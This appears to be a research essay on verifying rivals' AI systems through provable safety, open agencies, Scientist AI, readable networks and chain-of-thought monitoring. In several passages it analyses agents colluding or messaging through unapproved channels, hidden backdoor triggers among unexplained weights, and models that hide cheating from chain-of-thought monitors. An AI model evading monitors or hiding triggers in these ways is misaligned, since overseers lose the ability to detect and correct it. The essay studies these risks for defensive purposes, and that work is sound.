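Many readers first question the size of the model. One commenter on the 2022 post called the plan far too ambitious and wanted to begin with simulated worlds much simpler than ours, and davidad agreed. He expects the modelling to consist mostly of consolidating science that people already understand, and the superhuman ingenuity to go into engineering, during the search for policies. To suggest that people could review the result, he points to Google's codebase, which has several billion lines, every one of them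 reviewed by at least three people. But those reviewers have the same employer, and they can run the code to see whether it works. Experts from rival states would have reasons to dispute the lines that matter most, and they can't test some parts of the model, such as its account of war, by experiment.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the stronger claim that the world is too complex to model at all. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument would show only that a machine could have an accurate model, and davidad's plan also needs people to be able to read it.

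A second worry is that people cannot write down what they value, because they have no formal specification in their heads. They are also bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, so relying on their informal judgement might seem better. davidad answers that informal judgement is inconsistent between people and even within one person. He looks for a property strict enough to rule out some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a basic minimum, without formalising everything people want. He compares this approach to law, which has reduced harm by drawing increasingly formal lines.

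Rivals may find it easier than most to agree on a specification, because they need to agree only on what neither may do to the other. "Do not cause a blackout in the other country" is easy to express in a model of a grid, but "Do not coerce the other country" is hard to express, and an AI system could satisfy whatever substitute the parties chose while still coercing. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it.

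The most serious objection is that the plan moves the hard problem into the policy search. The commenter who summarised the plan noted that finding a policy which satisfies the theorem is "essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI", and that anything able to find one will also test every weakness in the theorem. davidad replies that it doesn't matter why a policy might misbehave, because if the checker has proved a property of the whole network, hidden goals and misguided training cannot make it violate the formal specification. He would accept that he avoids the central problem if that problem is building a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He regards his plan as a compromise, which he justifies by how little time he thinks remains.

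For rivals, the reply covers only the policy they deploy. The system that searches for that policy must be very capable, and it exists before there is any certificate. Whoever runs it could secretly give it a different specification. North and South would have to run the search jointly or monitor the computers that run it, and the certificate helps with neither.

### ARIA's programme, and its change of course

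davidad went on to lead a research programme, Safeguarded AI, at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. (He has stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name but still considers the programme an example of one.) Dalrymple's 2024 thesis calls for a "gatekeeper", an AI that uses a world model to make sure another AI stays within agreed limits. He divided the work into three technical areas, each aimed at a doubt that sceptics had raised:

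- Scaffolding would produce a modelling language and proof checker, against the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
- Machine learning would train a controller with proven limits on its risk that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation, against the claim that provable systems cannot compete.
- Applications would put such a system into actual use, against the claim that nobody would adopt it.

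The scaffolding was to be open to everyone, but the machine-learning work would stay secret in a single secure institution, because a method for building AI that provably follows any specification would also work for harmful ones.

Dalrymple also argued that success could make cooperation between rivals rational. In his model, two players each choose between the safe design and mainstream AI. Their incentives depend on how many years the safe route takes and what share of mainstream AI's profits it earns in the meantime. At 30 years and 3%, which he took to be the common perception, the players would not want even mutual cooperation. At 13 years and 6%, each player does best to cooperate if the other does.

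The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At the 5.33% he uses, the next ten years account for about 41% of the value of all future profits, so a safe route that earned 16.9% of normal profits for those ten years and normal profits afterward would keep about 66% of the total. The result also depends on the assumed chance that mainstream AI ends in disaster. The model doesn't include a player who declares the safe design and secretly builds the other.

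In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning area. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would be developed without his help. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the area into tooling.

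In 2026 ARIA also changed the programme's applications, cancelling a planned call for projects that control physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page for what is now a £59 million programme, the applications were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than general chat access. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA considers disproved. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and davidad became an adviser.

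In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives another reason for the change. The original programme was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. She now thinks a timely international consensus on this is less likely, and has turned to making society more resilient instead.

She promises an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents can write software, models and proofs for a small trusted checker to verify. She also promises demonstrations on real systems, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027. A good precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In 2025, davidad's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure.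 The firewall is far smaller than a model of two countries, and its specification is much easier to agree on.

Some of the earlier work continues. HASH, a start-up that ARIA funds, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. This work gives some idea of the effort needed to model one industry whose members want the model to be right.

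ARIA is therefore still building several things that a treaty of this kind would need, including a common modelling language, a checker, and ways for one organisation to rely on another's proof. It no longer plans the experiment that would have tested whether a controller trained to be provable can outperform an uncertified one. davidad expects ordinary AI progress to supply the missing capability. Ammann considers part of that expectation unsettled, because how much AI agents can contribute depends on whether frontier models stay reasonably steerable through 2030, although the toolkit should not require anyone to trust the agents blindly.

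## Drexler's open agency: separate systems that propose, judge and carry out plans

In Drexler's open agency, which gave davidad's plan its name, an outsider would inspect the record of what passes between the system's parts. The parts can therefore be ordinary trained networks that nobody can interpret, and the design needs neither a jointly written world model nor a proof. A state could keep such a record using the AI it already has and offer to show some of it to a rival.

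### From AI services to open agencies

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, objected that researchers usually modelled very capable AI as the mind of a single rational agent with its own goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) looked instead at how developers produce AI systems and at the services those systems provide, such as translating a text or designing a part. AI can also develop new services, so the range of services could grow to cover nearly everything without one agent in charge. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. Such services could also supply agents. The risks he discusses include services that make dangerous agents easier to build and services that help people with bad intentions.

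Drexler's 2023 post *The Open Agency Model* applies the idea to large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. A unitary agent keeps its goals and plans inside itself and acts on them. In an open agency, people prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models propose different plans. Other models compare and criticise the plans, and people use the criticism to choose one. Agents built for particular tasks then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check the results and prompt people to revise the plan. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for narrow jobs with fast decisions, such as driving a car.

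Drexler separates the roles of proposing, judging and carrying out plans, but he notes that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of them, and the same model could in principle fill them all.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose North and South, the two states that share a power line, also claim the same stretch of sea. A patrol boat from South rams a survey ship from North that is carrying 30 people, and the survey ship's engines fail. North uses an open agency for such crises.

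North's crisis staff write the goal: bring the crew home within two days, do not give up the claim to the waters, and fire nothing without the defence minister's order. Four planning models return eight plans. One is to send an unarmed tug and message South on the hotline. Another is to send the tug with two frigates, and a third is to seize the patrol boat.

The critic models then look for faults. One finds that the frigates would pass within range of a coastal missile battery, whose crew might think they were attacking. Another finds that the tug needs 14 hours to arrive and would be defenceless if the patrol boat came back. The minister sends the tug and keeps one frigate waiting 60 miles away. One agent plots the tug's course, another drafts the hotline message, and no agent has authority over weapons. A monitor hands the decision back to the minister if a warship from South comes within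 10 miles of the tug.

During the crisis North would show South almost nothing, because the plan depends on South not knowing where the frigate is. Afterwards it could show more:

| Step | What North could show | What North would keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The limits on force, even before any crisis | How much North was willing to concede |
| Proposals | How many plans there were, and that some were peaceful | The rejected plans, which North might use next time |
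| Criticism | Warnings that South might misread a move | Objections that expose weak points in North's fleet or its intelligence sources |
| Choice | The plan the minister chose, once the crew is home | The fallback plans and what would trigger them |
| Execution | Each agent's authority, including the lack of any over weapons | Routes, positions and codes |
| Monitoring | When the decision went back to the minister | What North's sensors can and cannot detect |

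The criticisms would be South's best evidence of how carefully North decides. They also list every problem North's own systems flagged in its plans, so North would guard them closely.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler suggests ways to reveal some information to a distrustful rival while protecting the rest. They include automatic redaction, filters on the questions a party may ask, set periods for access, and permissions that need several parties' consent. North could deposit the sealed record with a neutral body, which would open it after five years if both governments consented. But if North runs the redaction, South has to trust North about what was removed.

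### What South could not learn from the record

An inspector has to see a system's objective, beliefs and planning. An open agency makes only the objective readable, because people write it as a prompt, and the models may still have aims that the prompt does not mention. The beliefs and planning stay inside the networks. North could order each planning model to state how likely it thinks South is to open fire, but the model may have used a different figure to make its plan.

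In an online discussion, Drexler argued that people need to be able to interpret the proposals AI systems make, but have less need to understand the processes that develop them. The systems that carry out a plan have to be able to follow it, and people can reject a plan that is poorly explained. He also saw strong advantages in letting components communicate in strings of numbers, which can carry more information than words. Other systems might translate these messages for people, but he thought it unwise to rely on that. If components communicated this way, a rival would have to decode the messages that were supposed to make the design readable.

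One commenter on Drexler's post objected that a readable plan may still be deceptive, so people also need to examine the network's internal activity while it writes the plan. This is a strong objection, because if North's planning models were all biased towards confrontation, they might return eight well-explained plans that each put ships where a clash was likely. The critics might notice, but if they did not, South would find nothing wrong in the record either.

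Another commenter calculated how little information a person adds by choosing between plans. Picking one of eight plans supplies 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to single one out. Even picking one of four billion would supply only 32 bits, while a plan for an advanced task contains at least several thousand. The planning models determine nearly everything else in the plan. The commenter suggested showing people two plans at a time and giving the models each verdict before they produce the next pair. Reading four billion plans this way would supply two billion bits. Reading eight would supply 4 bits instead of 3, so in a fast crisis the minister's choices would still leave most of the plan to the models.

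The agency's record does not include decisions made outside the agency. The minister could agree on a plan with an admiral by telephone, or consult a different AI, and then run the agency until it proposed the plan already chosen.

### Whether the danger moves into one component

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligent AI, had criticised the services model in 2022. His essay responds to an imaginary version of Drexler, and he warns that he may have misrepresented the real one. Soares argues that if AI is divided into separate services, either the services lack the core of intelligence and cannot do the work that matters, or one of them is generally intelligent enough to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. He also expects undivided systems to improve so fast that they cause a catastrophe before people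 using the divided ones can prevent it.

Drexler's 2023 post rejects the assumption that the services must be weak and allows models of any ability in every role. That answers the first half of the dilemma but not the second. If North's planning model is far more capable than any person, safety depends on whether the critics can find the faults in its plans and will report them. Drexler would make the critics as capable as the planners. An agreement between rivals could slow the race toward undivided systems only if both sides kept to it, and South cannot tell from inspecting North's agency whether North also has an undivided system.

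The main disagreement is over whether very capable components would work together against the people they serve. Drexler thinks a sensible design makes this unlikely by giving the components opposed roles and different training, restricting their communication, and optimising each for its task rather than its own survival. North's planners could provoke a clash on purpose only if every critic stayed silent, despite being trained to find faults. A supporter in the comments on the 2023 post added that every deceptive answer stays in a log, and that people will stop using a model once they catch it lying. He guessed that the cross-checking would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. That legibility tax is small for one ministerial decision but large for thousands of drones.

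If the components are very capable models with similar training, they might predict each other well enough to cooperate without communicating, as in program equilibrium. North could reduce this risk by using models from unrelated developers, but it would hardly trust South's models.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives direct but discouraging evidence about whether AI systems can be kept separate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. All of them ran on one company's models, so the episode tested isolation more than Drexler's opposed roles. Still, South would have good reason to doubt an unsupported assurance that North's planners and critics cannot communicate.

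### Organisations that resist changing course

Drexler expects an open agency to accept new goals easily, because its planning models respond to whatever prompt they receive, whereas a unitary agent might defend the goals it has. The commenter who worried about deceptive plans disputed this too, noting that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts and are notoriously hard to redirect. Well-meaning parts can also produce a result none of them wants, as when fishing crews each take a reasonable catch but together wipe out the fish. A builder can also give a unitary agent a budget and a deadline, so those limits are not an advantage of the open agency.

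Another commenter wrote that resistance could start because each component is under strong pressure to obtain a larger budget, even if all of them mostly do what people intend. In North's agency, planning models that developers scored on successful naval operations could keep proposing such operations, and the agents that carry them out could keep reporting that they need more ships.

Drexler replies that AI components need not have the personal ambitions that people bring to an organisation. Their tasks have limits, finishing a task with few resources is part of doing it well, and the plans include provisions for revising them. This is persuasive about a single component but less so about the whole agency, because ant colonies keep pursuing goals without any ambitious ants. Drexler also cites human institutions, such as those that sent spacecraft to the Moon, as evidence that divided work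 succeeds, so the tendency of institutions to outlive their purposes is also evidence about how an agency might behave.

A rival might welcome some resistance to change. South would like North's limits on force to be hard to alter, and would worry more about an agency that a new minister could redirect with one prompt.

People are the slowest part of the structure. When a commenter complained about this, the supporter replied that AI models could judge whether plans fit people's preferences. That would speed up the response to an incoming missile, but the record would no longer include the minister's choice. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting depends on a human making that kind of choice.

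### Scientist AI: separating understanding from action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different division in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that the danger comes from combining great ability with the pursuit of goals, so they would build a system that has the ability without the goals. Their Scientist AI has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. Both attach estimates of uncertainty to their results. Developers would train the system to explain events, including what people say and do, and to estimate how likely those events are. Chatbots, by contrast, learn partly by imitating people and can pick up their habits of deception.

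The design includes precautions against goals emerging anyway. The training objective does not depend on how the system's answers affect the real world, so training does not reward the system for influencing events. Developers can also limit the system to hypothetical questions.

One use Bengio and colleagues propose for the Scientist AI is as a guardrail on ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms from the action, and the agent may proceed only if those probabilities are below limits that people have set. In the naval case, it might estimate a 6% chance that South fires on the two frigates. If North's limit were 2%, the guardrail would block that plan.

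This would give a rival an explicit belief to examine, which Drexler's record lacks. South could ask to see the limit and, later, the estimates, and check whether events that the system rated at 6% happened about six times in a hundred. Serious naval clashes are rare, though, so such a check might not mean much for decades. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system's theories to be readable, much as human scientific theories are, and would let people ask for the justification of each step in an explanation. But the inference machine would be a neural network that only approximates the right answers, so an outsider who read its explanations could not confirm that they produced the estimate.

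The Scientist AI could be one of the critics in Drexler's agency. Bengio and colleagues mainly want to prevent an AI from escaping its owner's control, whereas South also has to worry about what the owner, North, wants. North could ask the system how likely each of a thousand possible attacks was to succeed and order the best one. A system with no goals would then have done most of the planning for an attack. North could show South the log of its questions to prove that it had never asked such questions, but South would also learn from the log which of its moves worried North.

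## Neural networks built to be readable

Every component of Drexler's agency can be an opaque neural network, and so can the inference machine in the Scientist AI. Developers can also constrain a network during training so that people can read at least part of what happens inside it. Researchers have tried constraints ranging from deleting nearly all the weights to making the network express its predictions through named concepts.

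### Setting most weights to zero

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to compute the number it passes on. In an ordinary language model, a neuron may have thousands of connections, and it usually responds to many unrelated things. One explanation is that the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

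Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each block of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about 1 weight in 1,000 left. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

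The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the network ruined the model's performance on the task.

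The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, the part of a language model that copies information from one place in a text to another, then carries the result to where the model has to close the quotation.

The researchers also predicted a mistake by reading another circuit, which counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers had read the circuit correctly, because they predicted the mistake before anyone had observed it. But they spent about a day on each of the three circuits they worked out by hand, and they had picked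 tasks that looked simple.

### Circuits that misdescribe the network

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and also found smaller circuits in most cases. He then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The network had no reason to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. The search can evidently build a circuit for a task the network doesn't perform, using parts that do something else.

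Parts can also change their meaning when the search removes everything around them. One unit distinguished questions from statements in a circuit but not in the full network.

Drori also ran one search 100 times with different random starting points. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed almost completely on sentences with two men or two women, where the full network is right 81% of the time. An inspector who received one of these circuits would have an account of the network that was easy to follow but wrong.

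Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. He also froze the removed parts at zero, whereas OpenAI's researchers froze them at their average values, which he thinks might have given more faithful circuits. Using averages would also have given circuits of around 100 units for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

### How much of a sparse network people can explain

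In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. One rule was that the weight matters at the Python words "import" and "from". They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most a quarter.

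About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed reliably, compared with about 10% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in another small ordinary model. Sparse training made a large difference, but roughly 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still had no reliable explanation. The true share of explainable weights may be higher, because the rules could refer only to a few neighbouring words, so a weight that responds to something more abstract would fail even if its purpose were clear. However, a rule describes only when a weight matters and not what it does at that point.

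### Limiting how many neurons respond

Instead of constraining the weights, developers can limit how many neurons may be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained this way on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons in its main processing block, and only eight of them may be active for any one word.

To measure readability, the researchers had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use that description to decide which of 20 new passages would activate it. Its answers were right 87% of the time for the constrained model and 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, compared with 50% for guessing. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 of the constrained model's neurons are enough to nearly reproduce its prediction, "eat".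 One of them responds to hunger, and when the researchers set it to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely.

Such constraints may be less necessary than they seem. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models describe the computation as sparsely as the features that researchers extract with a separately trained network. That would make ordinary models easier to trace, but it wouldn't necessarily make each neuron easy to describe. In the test on children's stories, ordinary neurons scored only a little better than chance.

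### Forcing predictions through named concepts

In a network with a concept bottleneck, developers decide in advance what some of the internal numbers will mean. A network that identifies birds, for example, might first score each photograph for features such as "red wings" and "long beak", then work out the species from those scores alone. Developers train it on photographs that people have labelled with both the species and the features.

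No fixed list of concepts covers everything in ordinary text, so a language model built on such a list needs a way to handle the rest. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The team's software sorted the topics of millions of documents into more than 33,000 named concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text with them. The team inserted a module just before the model's output, with one channel for the named concepts and a second for concepts that nobody has named. Training penalises the second channel for duplicating the first. Whatever neither channel captures passes through as a residual.

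The score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of these contributions. Suppose a planning model is about to complete "We should" with either "wait" or "strike":

| Contribution from | "wait" | "strike" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept: diplomacy | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Named concept: military threat | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The model scores "strike" above "wait". An inspector who read only the named concepts would have predicted "wait", by 2.5 to 2.2. Because the parts add up exactly to the model's output, the inspector can at least see that the unnamed parts changed the result.

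An operator can also directly test whether a concept does what its label suggests by turning it up or down and watching the output change. But the concept module holds only 4% of the model's parameters. Most of the rest are in a network that works out how strongly each concept is present. An inspector who saw that "military threat" had contributed 1.9 to "strike" would still not know why the network had detected a threat.

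Information can also get around the named concepts. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, describe this leak as a common fault of image classifiers with concept bottlenecks. To prevent it, they replace the list of concepts with a written caption and give the classifier only the caption. The choice of words in a caption could still carry information that a reader would miss, which is also a risk with models that reason in text.

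*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes other remedies. Some designs train the unnamed channel against an opponent so that it loses any information about the named concepts. Other networks have internal states that must be combinations of entries from a fixed codebook. Nobody has to label any text for a codebook, but people have to work out what each entry means.

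### Dividing a network into modules

Modular networks contain separate sub-networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, these are called experts, and a small router saves computation by sending each word to only a few of them. An inspector could look for an expert that handles naval tactics and check when the router uses it, but Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that the units inside the active experts still respond to many unrelated things. Leskelä's doubt that useful modules can be independent of their context applies here too. Gao and colleagues hope that giving the experts sparse weights would make such models use less computation and be easier to read.

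A much stricter approach avoids training. Tracr, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention among the earlier readable designs, is a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a neural network. An inspector could receive the program, run the same compiler and check that the weights match. This comes close to the game in which players show each other their source code. But someone has to write the program, and nobody knows how to write one that does what a large language model does.

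### Rudin's argument and the measured cost

According to Leskelä, Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that some readable model will probably match the accuracy of an opaque one. Suppose a bank uses ten facts about each borrower to predict which loans will fail. Thousands of formulas might be almost equally accurate, and some of them may be short enough to read. If the same were true of advanced AI, rivals could agree on readable designs without losing accuracy.

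Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. At the lower figure, a training run that takes a month for an ordinary model would take more than eight years on the same computers. Much of this difference comes from the hardware. The fastest circuits on an AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, which is inefficient when a few nonzero weights are scattered through a block of zeros. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion.

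Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers argue that even purpose-built chips could not close it, because a chip that can route every weight individually needs extra wiring. They do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier, but hope to scale them to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method comes at "a terrible cost". A late-2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists the extra computation and the difficulty of scaling as unsolved problems.

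The other designs add much less overhead. The children's-story model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model that predicted text equally well, but only a few of its neurons are active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons per layer.

Guide Labs reports the smallest penalty. The company trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation, and says the penalty was small and stayed the same as scale increased. It also reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times as much computation. This second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module, because Steerling-8B also had less training.

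These results do not conflict, because the designs make different amounts of the network readable. OpenAI's researchers constrained nearly every weight, whereas Guide Labs constrained a thin module just before the output and left the network before it mostly unchanged. Rivals who wanted to read only the last step could probably afford to, but reading everything before it is much more expensive with current methods.

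Rudin's argument partly withstands this evidence. She claims that a readable model of equal accuracy often exists, while the experiments show that one way of finding readable language models takes a lot of compute. Some of OpenAI's results support her claim. When the researchers kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the network larger, it became more capable and easier to read, as one would expect if a larger set of possible networks contains more good ones.

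The argument is strongest for predictions from inputs that already mean something to people, such as a borrower's income. Leskelä doubts that it extends to general intelligence, and Gao and colleagues offer some support for that doubt. They concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no readable equivalent would exist.

### Whether readability survives scale

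The readable circuits found so far do very little, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the forum post that announced OpenAI's paper. He asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than a few neurons. Rivals inspecting each other's models would most want to read those goals.

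The evidence on scale is mixed. OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Madsen and colleagues, by contrast, report that larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, identified the named concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. But a model can get better at matching 33,000 labels without its planning becoming any clearer. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) warns that findings from small models and simplified tasks may not transfer to realistic use. It adds that the field has no agreed standard of success, which would make it hard to write a readability requirement into an agreement.

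OpenAI's researchers have also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with translators, called bridges, between corresponding layers, so that either model can take over the computation from the other partway through. In one test, on the quotation-mark task, they changed the sparse model's internal record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second test worked less well.

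They suggest that developers could build such a pair for one narrow subject, such as deception or the pursuit of goals, because that would cost far less than explaining everything. A rival could then keep its strongest model and pay only for the sparse companion. But the inspector would be reading the companion, and its account of the strongest model might be wrong outside the examples that developers used to train the pair.

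### What an adversary would need

Most of this research assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the researcher. Suppose North trains a weight-sparse network, declares the design to South and invites inspectors. South would learn a good deal from an explanation of the most important weights if North is honest, but if North wants to hide an order to attack, it will put the order among the weights that nobody can explain. It may not need many weights, since a circuit for closing quotation marks takes only nine connections.

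The usual measurements might not find it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim judge a weight by how much removing it changes predictions on ordinary text, so a weight that matters only after a secret phrase would appear to do nothing. South also could not treat every idle part as suspicious, because training often produces neurons that almost never respond to anything. In the children's-story model, 3.5% of the neurons (about 1,400) were like this.

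The two sides could agree that North must delete every part of its network that stays idle on a large body of text that both choose, then show that the network still works. This would remove a simple hidden trigger. North could get around this rule by building the trigger out of neurons that also do ordinary work, and the inspectors would then have to explain everything each neuron does.

South would also need to know how North measured readability. Drori warns that researchers who aim only for small circuits and good performance are likely to get explanations that are appealing but misleading. North would gain by producing such explanations deliberately, training the network until it passed the agreed test. South's inspectors should therefore choose some of their tests after North has finished training. A commenter on Drori's post proposed something similar for research, in which an adversary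 chooses which parts of the network to switch off when checking a circuit.

Whoever labels the training text decides what the named concepts mean. If North's software does the labelling, it could file plans to disable a power station under "infrastructure maintenance", and the declared concepts would look harmless. South could supply some of the labelled examples, or the two sides could negotiate the list of concepts, much as davidad's parties negotiate their specification. South could then ask North to turn the concept "attack" down to zero and give the model a planning exercise. If the model still produced a competent attack plan, that ability would have to lie outside the "attack" concept.

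All of these tests need white-box access, which outside evaluators rarely have, even when the developer is friendly. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined 21 laws, agreements and other governance instruments and concluded that independent evaluators mostly work from a system's outputs, which cannot rule out a hidden objective. They consider interpretability necessary for ruling one out, but not yet mature enough to do so on its own.

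The strongest result they cite comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In realistic tests of concealment, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If South's inspectors checked 10,000 honest answers, the probes would wrongly flag about 100. Probes have to learn from known examples of deception, so South would have to get examples from North's model that resembled whatever North was hiding.

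The demands are easier to meet for a small network with a narrow task. A sparse model with tens of millions of nonzero weights might be able to check whether a launch order carries the required authorisations, though it could not plan a naval operation. Inspectors could try to account for every weight in such a network, and the extra computation would matter much less.

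## Keeping AI reasoning in readable text

People can already read one part of the leading reasoning models, the chain of thought. Developers could agree to keep it readable without constraining every weight the way sparse networks do. This is the closest rival developers have come to discussing a commitment about design. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who spoke for themselves and not for their employers. So far the discussion has produced recommendations and voluntary disclosures.

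### Why reasoning models think in text

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers once through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. The model then adds the token to the text and starts again at the bottom of the stack. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the written token.

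Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, argues that monitoring works because standard designs cannot reason at length without a chain of thought. For example, a model with 100 layers, each able to do one step, might face a problem that takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The model can finish at most 100 steps before it has to write something down, so it needs at least ten passes. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the text for signs of a harmful plan, but it will miss harm that takes little reasoning.

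Two kinds of change could end this. The first is to let the model reason in internal vectors, long lists of numbers that it feeds back into its first layer instead of a token. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 numbers can hold thousands of times as much. This could save a lot of computation, but nobody could read the reasoning as words. A related design, the looped transformer, runs its layers several times before it writes anything. With ten loops, the 100-layer model could finish the 1,000-step problem without writing a word.

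The other is to train on the text itself. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for its chain of thought, so disguising that text earns no extra reward. If they also penalise the model whenever the text mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak warns that training can also shape the text indirectly, and that nobody knows how much this harms monitoring. Rewarding a model for short reasoning, for example, encourages it to write less down.

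### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. They are of three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence that the change affected the answer.
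- A process test uses a problem with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, researchers can measure some property of the result separately, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it.

The charts use a score called G-mean², which is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without the property that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the first group and clears 80% of the second scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

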